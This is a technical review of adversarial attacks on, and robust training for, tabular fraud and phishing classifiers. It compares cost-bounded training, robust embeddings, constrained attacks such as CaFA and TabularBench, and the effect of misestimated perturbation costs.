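$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(Q\bar x,\theta),y\big)\qquad\text{on unaltered rows}$$

$$Q\leftarrow Q-\beta\,\nabla_Q\,\ell\big(f(Q\tilde x',\theta),y\big)\qquad\text{on attacked rows } \tilde x'$$

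The later layers never train on attacked rows, so only changing the embeddings can reduce the damage from an easy switch. If fraudsters can easily swap gmail.com for yahoo.com, moving their embeddings closer together reduces the effect of the swap.

A decision tree can still separate two vectors that are almost identical, since a split can fall anywhere between them. The algorithm therefore next groups a field's embedding vectors that are closer together than a threshold and replaces each group with its average. The merged vectors then go to an ordinary tree library as input features, without adversarial training of the trees.

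If gmail.com and yahoo.com are in the same merged group, they have the same vector, so switching between them can't change the output of any model that uses the embeddings. Deleting the column would also guarantee this, but with merging the model can still distinguish these domains from rr.com.

Merging two values by giving them the same vector discards evidence when prices are asymmetric. For example, a fraudster with $1 can switch from a paid address to a free one but not back, so a paid address remains useful evidence of honesty.

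Both parts of the procedure matter. In a test on the bank applications, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues used boosted stumps, an ensemble of trees that each make a single split. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent. Zero means no merging, and higher settings merge more distant vectors:

| Embeddings | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating updates | 74.9 / 48.3 | 74.1 / 51.9 | 71.9 / 61.4 | 71.6 / 70.9 | 68.1 / 67.7 |
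| Ordinary adversarial training | 74.3 / 48.3 | 72.4 / 51.0 | 71.8 / 55.1 | 70.8 / 53.3 | 70.8 / 53.4 |
| Random | 74.5 / 49.1 | 71.7 / 44.7 | 71.7 / 44.7 | 71.7 / 44.7 | 68.8 / 47.3 |

Without merging, even the best embeddings give no protection. Merging random embeddings only loses information. According to the paper, even slight merging improves robustness significantly, but the large gains start at 0.10.

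It is also unclear which setting the paper used. Its parameter list gives 0.9, but its main result for these stumps, 68.1% clean and 67.7% robust, exactly matches the 0.20 column. A setting of 0.15 would have been better on both measures.

### A benchmark with prices

Earlier work often tested robustness on data that nobody has a reason to falsify, such as measurements from breast cancer scans. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues chose three large financial datasets and priced the changes an attacker could make:

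| | IEEE-CIS | BAF | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | about 600,000 card payments | 1 million credit applications | about 20 million simulated card payments |
| Cheap changes | device $0.10, many email domains | device details $0.10, postcode feature $1 | nearby city, at $0.10 per km |
| Expensive changes | card $20 or $25, some email domains | proof of income $10, valid phone number $10 | distant city, card |
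| Budget in the tree tests | $10 | $1 | $100 |

The city is where the purchase took place, so a fraudster has to travel to change it.

They balanced the data so that half the rows are fraudulent, and attacked with the graph search over real rows. The attacker only tries to make fraudulent rows pass as honest. A model that labels every row honest therefore scores 50% with or without an attack, so a robust accuracy near 50% can mean that almost every fraud gets through.

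### Results for neural networks

On all three datasets, Cat-PGD gave TabNet higher clean and robust accuracy than the original cost-bounded training at every budget tested. For card payments, accuracy falls steeply as the budget rises to $1, levels off, and falls again once the budget covers the expensive email domains, as expected when each value has its own price. The two methods differ in both the prices and the simplex constraint, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

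At the budgets in the table above, TabNet's clean and robust accuracies were:

| | No defence | Cat-PGD | Robust embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 79.0 / 40.1 | 74.9 / 72.6 | 69.0 / 61.9 |
| BAF | 75.5 / 48.3 | 70.9 / 70.4 | 69.9 / 67.9 |
| Credit | 83.1 / 70.6 | 72.8 / 72.6 | 82.1 / 71.5 |

The $10 model for card payments has 74.9% clean accuracy, compared with 69% for the original $10 model, which was barely more accurate than a model with the changeable fields masked. Only part of that difference comes from the defence, because the undefended network is also two points better this time. On Credit, Cat-PGD loses more than ten points of clean accuracy to gain two points of robust accuracy, which few defenders would accept.

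Adversarial training can collapse on tabular data, as it does on images. With a $100 budget on IEEE-CIS, robust accuracy on the test data rose to 61.2% by epoch 15, then fell to 53.4% by epoch 20. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues responded by training for fewer epochs. If they chose the number of epochs using test results, the reported robustness at large budgets is slightly too high.

In *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, Zhou, Han and colleagues penalise the model's sensitivity to categorical features instead of running an attack during training. They report average gains of about 0.4% to 12.2% in accuracy under attack over the best robust training methods.

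### Results for trees

LightGBM and CatBoost are two widely used libraries for boosted decision trees. Their clean and robust accuracies, along with those of a random forest, were:

| | LightGBM | Random forest | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, no defence | 81.2 / 53.9 | 83.6 / 48.0 | 76.5 / 51.1 |
| IEEE-CIS, robust embeddings | 79.3 / 78.5 | 81.0 / 81.0 | 76.1 / 72.0 |
| BAF, no defence | 74.1 / 49.2 | 72.3 / 42.8 | 74.4 / 48.2 |
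| BAF, robust embeddings | 68.1 / 67.5 | 65.8 / 65.8 | 67.2 / 67.2 |
| Credit, no defence | 83.1 / 69.9 | 78.0 / 55.2 | 83.3 / 71.7 |
| Credit, robust embeddings | 79.6 / 72.5 | 73.4 / 66.7 | 79.7 / 71.9 |

On card payments, LightGBM gains 24.6 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.9 points of clean accuracy, and the random forest beats the adversarially trained network on both measures. The random forest's clean and robust scores are equal, which suggests that after merging, nearly every change within the attacker's budget leaves the forest's input the same. An older method that trains forests against L-infinity attacks reached only 69.0% on both measures.

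A forest trained without the device and email columns would be equally robust to a $10 attack, since changing the card costs at least $20. The paper doesn't include that baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 81.0% depends on the embeddings.

The gains on BAF came with a drop of about six or seven points in clean accuracy. Embeddings from a newer network, FT-Transformer, made the drop smaller, and LightGBM with these embeddings reached 71.4% on both measures. A better source network therefore seems to help the trees too.

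On Credit, CatBoost loses 3.6 points of clean accuracy and gains only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. Geography may be part of the reason. Merging divides cities into separate groups, but a fraudster with $100 can travel 1,000 km from any starting point, so wherever the border between two groups lies, some cities just across it are cheap to reach. Email domains don't have this problem, because a cheap domain is cheap for everyone.

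### Stumps trained in an L1 ball

The follow-up paper also tests training in an L1 ball, but only for stumps. The method comes from *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). Under an L1 limit, all features share one budget, and finding the worst attack on an ensemble of stumps becomes NP-complete, again because of the knapsack problem. Wang and colleagues divide the budget into small portions and process the features one at a time to compute a lower bound on the score an attacker can force. Training then adds the stump that does best under this bound.

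| | No defence | L1 training | Robust embeddings | Minutes, L1 training | Minutes, robust embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 66.9 / 44.7 | 52.4 / 11.1 | 66.3 / 66.3 | 233.3 | 9.6 |
| BAF | 74.1 / 46.8 | 64.8 / 33.5 | 68.1 / 67.7 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Credit | 82.1 / 70.9 | 61.7 / 61.3 | 80.6 / 71.4 | 174.7 | 3.3 |

The times for robust embeddings include training the stumps, which takes a few seconds. L1 training is slow because its running time grows with the product of the numbers of rows, columns and stumps, and two of the datasets have more than 200 columns after encoding.

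Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that L1 distance alone is not sufficient for tabular data. But their L1-trained stumps are less robust than undefended ones on all three datasets, and on IEEE-CIS they score far below a model that labels every payment legitimate. This looks more like failed training than a fair test of the L1 norm. The method does work on numeric data. On pictures of shoes, Wang and colleagues reduced the upper bound on error under L1 attack from 57.1% with L-infinity training to 32.2%.

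A plain L1 ball is particularly unsuitable for one-hot columns. A column contains only 0 or 1, so a stump that splits at 0.5 is safe from any change smaller than 0.5. Training with a radius below 0.5 therefore does not account for category switches at all, while a larger radius lets the attack flip any single column, including those that no fraudster controls, and leaves the stumps little to rely on. The result is good evidence against using a plain L1 ball on one-hot stumps, but the comparison still lacks a neural network trained in a norm ball.

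### What binning gives up

A cost matrix needs a finite list of values, so the follow-up paper sorts each numeric feature into ten bins and treats the bins as categories. The original method set a cost per unit of change, with separate costs for raising and lowering a value. The follow-up paper instead sets a cost for each pair of bins.

Suppose overstating income costs $1 per extra dollar and one bin runs from $40,000 up to $50,000. An applicant earning $49,999 can reach the next bin for $1, while one earning $40,000 must spend $10,000. The matrix has a single entry for both applicants. If the defender enters $10,000, training leaves out the $1 attack. If the defender enters $1, training includes every real attack but treats everyone in the bin as if they were at its upper edge. Narrower bins reduce the problem but make the vectors longer.

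Binning also prevents the model from distinguishing between values in the same bin. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues found no improvement from using more than ten bins, so the lost detail probably mattered little on their data.

In return, the matrix can express costs that a price per unit can't. A fake payslip costs about $10 whatever income it states, and the price of moving to a city depends on which city the fraudster starts from. In neural networks, numeric features can keep the original treatment while only categorical features use matrices, which seems better when a price per unit is realistic.

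## Exact search, newer attacks and wrong cost estimates

Most of the robustness figures so far come from attacks that can miss the lowest-cost evasion, so the defences may be weaker than they look. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with an exact search.

Their dataset describes 11,055 websites, of which 4,898 are phishing sites, pages that imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. Each of the 30 features is −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate). The attacker can only move values upwards, by removing suspicious signs, and pays for each change:

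| Type of feature | Examples | −1 to 0 | −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | link addresses, security certificate, where a form sends its data | 1 | 2 |
| Semi-domain | length of domain registration, listing in Google's index | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | age of the domain, web traffic, DNS record | 4 | 8 |

The costs represent how long a change takes the attacker, not dollars. A cost of 1 means the attacker can make the change within a day, and a cost of 4 means it takes weeks.

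### The cheapest way past a phishing detector

Allagan and colleagues trained four types of model in the standard way and selected 300 phishing sites that all four detected. They then ran uniform-cost search, the exact method Kireev and colleagues had used to check their greedy search. It tries altered versions of a site's row in order of increasing cost until one fools the model. The search took a median of 0.3 seconds per site.

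| Model | Clean accuracy | Median cost of evasion | Middle half of sites | Edits on the three most edited features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 82% |

A budget of 2 allows two small surface changes or one large one. With a budget of 4, the attacker got 98% of the sites past the gradient-boosted trees. Against that model, the attacker most often edited the link addresses, the certificate and the form's destination, which are all surface features.

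The four medians are identical, but they could not have differed much, because costs are whole numbers, the smallest cost of a step is 1, and few sites need more than 3.

Attackers don't need an exact search to do this damage. With a budget of 2, exact search leaves 22% of sites unable to evade the gradient-boosted trees, and a greedy search limited to 50 queries leaves 30%.

Removing features gave limited protection against evasion. One reduced set kept eight features, mostly infrastructure but also the certificate. Accuracy fell to between 87% and 90%. The median cost stayed at 2 because nearly every lowest-cost attack began with the certificate. Allagan and colleagues then prevented attacks from making any infrastructure feature fully legitimate. With this restriction, 17% to 19% of sites could no longer evade the three tree-based models at any cost up to 18, but every site could still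 evade logistic regression.

All six feature sets in the study included at least one low-cost feature, so the study lacks the masked baseline, a model without any surface features. The minimum cost of a step against that model would be 3.

### Does the cost floor bind every classifier?

Allagan and colleagues conclude that no classifier can get past a certain cost floor unless the defender changes the features or the prices. Their argument rests on a short proposition. Let $c_{\min}$ be the price of the cheapest single step. Fix a classifier, and suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the phishing sites it detects can evade it with one step at that price. Then

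$$\Pr(\text{cheapest evasion}\le c_{\min})\ \ge\ \alpha$$

This is true by definition, because if 31% of the sites can evade at a cost of 1, then at least 31% have a minimum evasion cost of at most 1. But $\alpha$ depends on the classifier, and is zero for a classifier that ignores the low-cost features.

Take a phishing site with values of −1 for the certificate, +1 for the form's destination and −1 for the domain's age, and two possible classifiers:

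| Classifier | Accepts a site if | Cheapest evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all three | the three values add up to at least 0 | improve the certificate by one step, cost 1 |
| Uses domain age | the domain's age is at least 0 | improve the domain's age by one step, cost 4 |

Both models receive the same features with the same perturbation costs, but fooling the second costs an attacker four times as much. Cost-bounded training is meant to make a model more like the second.

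The proposition doesn't explain the observed median either. It implies a median of 1 if at least half of the sites can evade at a cost of 1, but only 31% can on the full feature set. Allagan and colleagues also write that the median can't exceed the lowest perturbation cost, but in their own results the median is 2 and the lowest cost is 1.

Their experiment shows that ordinary training produces detectors that rely heavily on features an attacker can change in a day, which is a reason to try cost-bounded training. It doesn't show that such training must fail, because they didn't adversarially train any of the four models.

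As with the card payments, if attackers can afford to set the cheap features to any value, a robust model's accuracy is limited by how informative the expensive features are. Nobody has measured this limit for phishing. The eight-feature models' accuracy of 87% to 90% still comes partly from the certificate.

### Attacks that respect relations between features

Neither the phishing study nor the cost model accounts for relations between features. For example, a page can't have both 100% empty links and 20% external links. Two projects have built attacks that account for such relations.

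*CaFA* mines the relations from the data. It uses database software to find combinations of values that almost never occur together, and turns the 5,000 best into rules. The attack then works in three stages:

1. It follows the gradient in steps proportional to each feature's range, moving no numeric feature by more than a thirtieth of that range and keeping categories whole.
2. It repeats the attack while freezing the least useful features one at a time, so that few features change.
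3. A logic solver adjusts the row until it satisfies the rules, if it can.

The results below are for ordinary neural networks. Each cell gives the share of altered rows that fool the model, then the share that fool it and also satisfy the rules:

| Dataset | Standard PGD | CaFA |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 100% / 0.3% | 63.5% / 58.5% |
| Bank marketing | 100% / 4.9% | 44.7% / 27.3% |
| Income | 100% / 3.5% | 65.2% / 32.4% |

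PGD's near-total failure is partly due to its settings, which let it move each normalized feature by up to 100. But the table shows that an attack can fool a model every time and still be almost useless to a real attacker.

The mined rules are also imperfect. On the bank data, they rejected about 12% of genuine rows and accepted a quarter of the rows that the researchers had deliberately made impossible. CaFA's success rate on this data was about 78% with a small, weak set of rules and about 30% with the best set. Some of that drop reflects real limits on attackers, and some comes from rules that wrongly forbid possible rows.

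The researchers also tried the attacks on 11 real phishing pages. They managed to edit about 55% of them to evade the detector and still work. The mined rules gave no improvement over changing as few features as possible, though 11 pages are too few to be conclusive.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, wrote the relations by hand instead. Their benchmark covers over 200 models and five datasets, on phishing, loans, botnets, malware and survival in intensive care. Its attack, from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), combines a fast gradient method with a slower genetic search. The gradient method maximizes the loss minus a penalty for every broken rule, and repairs the row after each step (*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*). A row that still breaks a rule counts as a failed attack.

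Attacks are much more effective when their search follows the rules. One normally trained phishing detector had a robust accuracy of 90.1% against an attack that ignored the rules and 10.8% against one that followed them. Zeng and colleagues' loan attacks showed a similar gap.

### What the benchmark says about adversarial training

TabularBench also compares ordinary training with adversarial training. These are robust accuracies for five types of neural network, for an attacker who can change a row by an L2 distance of at most 0.5:

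| Network | Phishing, ordinary | Phishing, adversarial | Loans, ordinary | Loans, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 10.8% | 56.2% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 49.5% | 69.8% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| STG | 58.0% | 90.0% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 11.0% | 91.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improved robustness in every case, but on the loan data STG became much less robust and TabNet's robustness fell to zero.

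The measure also counts only one class, the phishing sites or the loans that a lender should reject, so a model that flags every site would score 100%. TabNet, which scores 91.8% on phishing, comes close to doing this. It flags 99% of phishing sites but also 59% of legitimate ones, and its overall accuracy is 70%. On the loans, adversarial training made TabNet stop flagging anything. Kireev and colleagues used the same type of network, so anyone repeating their work should check for both outcomes.

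TabTransformer's result on phishing is more convincing. Its robust accuracy rose by 48 points, while its overall clean accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 93.1%.

Later work on three of these datasets tested tabular foundation models, which classify rows of a new table from labelled examples without retraining. On the loan data, two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, had robust accuracies of 8.5% and 10.2%. Replacing some of the labelled examples with attacked versions raised one model's robust accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2%. The same paper reports 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG, compared with 12.1% in the table above. The figures are probably for different versions of the model, since TabularBench also trained versions with added synthetic rows.

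Neither project tested a model trained with attacker costs. CaFA's targets were all normally trained. Its developers call adversarial training the natural defence, but warn that running their attack on every training batch may take too long. CaFA's measure of cost doesn't use prices. A newer tool by Silva and colleagues gives less weight to implausible rows, but plausibility is also judged by distance, and the case study covers a single network intrusion detector.

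TabularBench includes only L2 and L-infinity limits, but its software accepts other distances if the user supplies a projection. The sorting method for the cost ball is such a projection, so the comparison that Kireev and colleagues left out would need little new code for the attack. Somebody would still have to assign costs to the benchmark's features.

### Adding relations to the cost ball

Some relations between features would be easy to include in cost-bounded training. TabularBench has 14 rules for phishing sites. Seven are linear, such as the rule that the hostname can't be longer than the whole address. The points that satisfy a linear rule form a convex set, so Dykstra's algorithm could project onto the intersection of these sets and the cost ball.

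The other seven rules are conditional, such as "if the address contains http, it contains a slash". A continuous relaxation makes these rules nearly meaningless, because an address with 0.001 slashes counts as containing one. Enforcing them properly requires the slow search over whole values that the relaxation was meant to avoid.

### When every price is wrong by the same factor

Even a perfect search gives the wrong answer if the prices are wrong. Let $c(\delta)$ be the true cost of a change and $\hat c(\delta)$ the defender's estimate. If every estimate is $s$ times the true price, then

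$$\hat c(\delta)\le\varepsilon\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c(\delta)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{s}$$

so doubling every price has the same effect as halving the budget. The large profit that an attacker with $1,000 made against the $10 home loan model is therefore also what a defender risks by overestimating every price by a factor of 100.

### When the ratios are wrong

Errors in the ratios between prices change the shape of the cost ball, and no budget can undo that. A larger budget can still cover every real attack. Suppose no estimated price is more than $k$ times the true one. For any change within the attacker's true budget of $\varepsilon$,

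$$\hat c(\delta)=\sum_i\hat c_i(\delta_i)\ \le\ k\sum_i c_i(\delta_i)\ \le\ k\varepsilon$$

so training with a budget of $k\varepsilon$ includes it. The argument also holds for asymmetric prices and categories, as long as the condition holds for each direction and each switch. It fails if the defender treats a field as impossible to change and the attacker finds a way to change it, because the estimated price is then infinite and no $k$ is large enough.

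Take three numeric fields and an attacker with $10:

| Field | True price per unit | Estimated price | Real attacker's reach | Reach in training at $10 | Reach in training at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $2 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| B | $4 | $2 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| C | $5 | $5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The estimate for A is twice the true price, so $k=2$. Training with a budget of $10 misses the larger half of the changes to A that the attacker can afford. Training with a budget of $20 covers every attack the attacker can afford, but also includes a change of 10 units to B, which actually costs $40. In general, if some estimates are also too low by a factor of up to $m$, the training set can include attacks that cost $mk$ times the attacker's budget.

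Lowering only the doubtful price is better. If A might cost as little as $1, the defender can set its price to $1 and keep the budget at $10. Training then covers every real attack, while B's reach stays at 5 and C's at 2. The attacks covered this way are always a subset of those covered with the larger budget, because the larger budget is equivalent to dividing every price by $k$, including the prices that were already right. This also supports Kireev and colleagues' advice to use a lower bound for each price.

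Wrong ratios can also direct training at the wrong feature. Suppose a linear model's score rises by 2 for each unit of A and by 6 for each unit of B, and doesn't depend on C:

| Field | Rise per estimated dollar | Rise per true dollar |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1.5 |

The defender thinks B is the weak point. If training cuts B's coefficient from 6 to 2, each estimated dollar spent on either field raises the score by 1, and the model looks three times as robust. But the real attacker spends the $10 on A, which raises the score by 20 both before and after training. Training has therefore reduced the model's reliance on B by two thirds without making it more secure.

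For categorical features, a wrong cost estimate changes the set of real attacks only if it moves the total cost of some combination of changes across the budget. If faking a device costs $0.50 rather than the estimated $0.10, a fraudster with $10 can still afford the same changes to a card payment. If a different type of card costs $8 rather than the estimated $20, the fraudster can afford it, but a model trained with a $10 budget has only seen cards that are about half switched. Here $k=20/8=2.5$, so training with a $25 budget would cover the attack.

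### How much did prices matter for phishing?

Allagan and colleagues repeated their search with different prices. The results are for the gradient-boosted trees, with all features unless the table states otherwise:

| Change to the prices | Median cost of evasion |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Surface features × 2 | 4 |
| Surface features × 3 | 6 |
| Surface features × 4 | 8 |
| Semi-domain features × 0.5 or × 2 | 2 |
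| Infrastructure features × 0.5 or × 2 | 2 |
| Certificate priced as a semi-domain feature | 2 |
| The same, with only eight features | 3 |
| Every price changed at random by up to 20% | 2 |

(The median in the last row must be rounded, since randomly changed prices are no longer whole numbers.)

The perturbation costs of features that attackers don't need hardly matter, so a defender should spend most effort on estimating the costs of the features that the lowest-cost attacks use.

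The most informative test is the fourfold increase, which raises the cost of a step on a surface feature to 4, the same as a step on an infrastructure feature and more than a semi-domain step, which costs 3. Even so, 82% of the attacks' edits were to the same three surface features. Attacks therefore target those features largely because the model relies on them heavily, and not only because they cost little to change. This weakens Allagan and colleagues' conclusion that robustness depends on the economics of features rather than on the model, because training can change what a model relies on.

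All these tests change the attacker's costs against fixed models, so they don't show what happens when a defender trains with the wrong cost ratios. Testing that would mean training several cost-bounded models with deliberately distorted costs and attacking them all at the true costs.

### What is known about real attackers

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics to defeat machine-learning systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for network intrusion, citing the earlier paper's observation that no concrete evidence shows a real attacker ever using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

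This objection to cost-bounded training is weaker than it seems. The defender uses gradients to find a model's weak points quickly, but a fraudster can find the same ones by trying a new email address and then a new device. In the phishing study, 50 queries did nearly as much damage as an exact search. Still, training against the worst affordable attack may prepare the model for a more skilled opponent than it will usually face.

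Practitioners' answers support a similar view. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI. In only 4.1% of cases could outsiders both submit inputs and access the model itself, as a gradient attack requires. Without the need for access to the model, the share rose to 34.6%. They also asked how many queries an outsider could make:

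| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Kireev and colleagues tested their models with a graph search that takes thousands of queries per row, and at most about 24% of these systems would allow that many. Their tests therefore assume a better-informed attacker than most companies face. Only 4.8% of the respondents worked in finance or insurance, so the figures are weak evidence about fraud in particular.

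Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) doubt that most companies need robust models. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, they argue that many of these threats don't justify the cost of a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or a fix outside the model works better. In their 2023 version, they reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and noted that one common problem was that academics had carried them out without malice. A bank's fix outside the model might be to confirm payments from new devices by phone. In the cost model, this raises the cost of changing the device, so such fixes can work together with adversarial training.

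### From field evidence to prices

None of this shows how much it costs to change a feature. Grosse and colleagues call for cost-based assessments, since attackers act only if the benefit exceeds the cost, but they surveyed defenders about access, not about what attackers spend. Their earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), covered the attacks companies had met or feared, and found that companies had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target.

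The phishing study has the most useful field evidence for setting perturbation costs. Allagan and colleagues cite measurements of real phishing campaigns, which had a median length of under 21 hours; 95% ended within 72 hours. A three-day campaign can't wait for a new domain to age, which is good support for assigning higher costs to infrastructure features than to surface features.

It gives much weaker support for the exact numbers. If cost were proportional to time, a change that takes several weeks would cost at least 14 times as much as one that takes a day, instead of 4 times. For training, setting the cost of slow changes too low is at least safer than setting it too high. Time also doesn't add up the way the cost model requires, because an attacker can make two one-day changes on the same day. Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that converting their units into market prices is still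 an open problem.

Field evidence can therefore help a defender rank the features, rule out changes that take too long, and decide how many queries to assume. Darknet listings give prices for a few items. The defender still has to guess the budget for cost-bounded training and the required profit for utility-bounded training.
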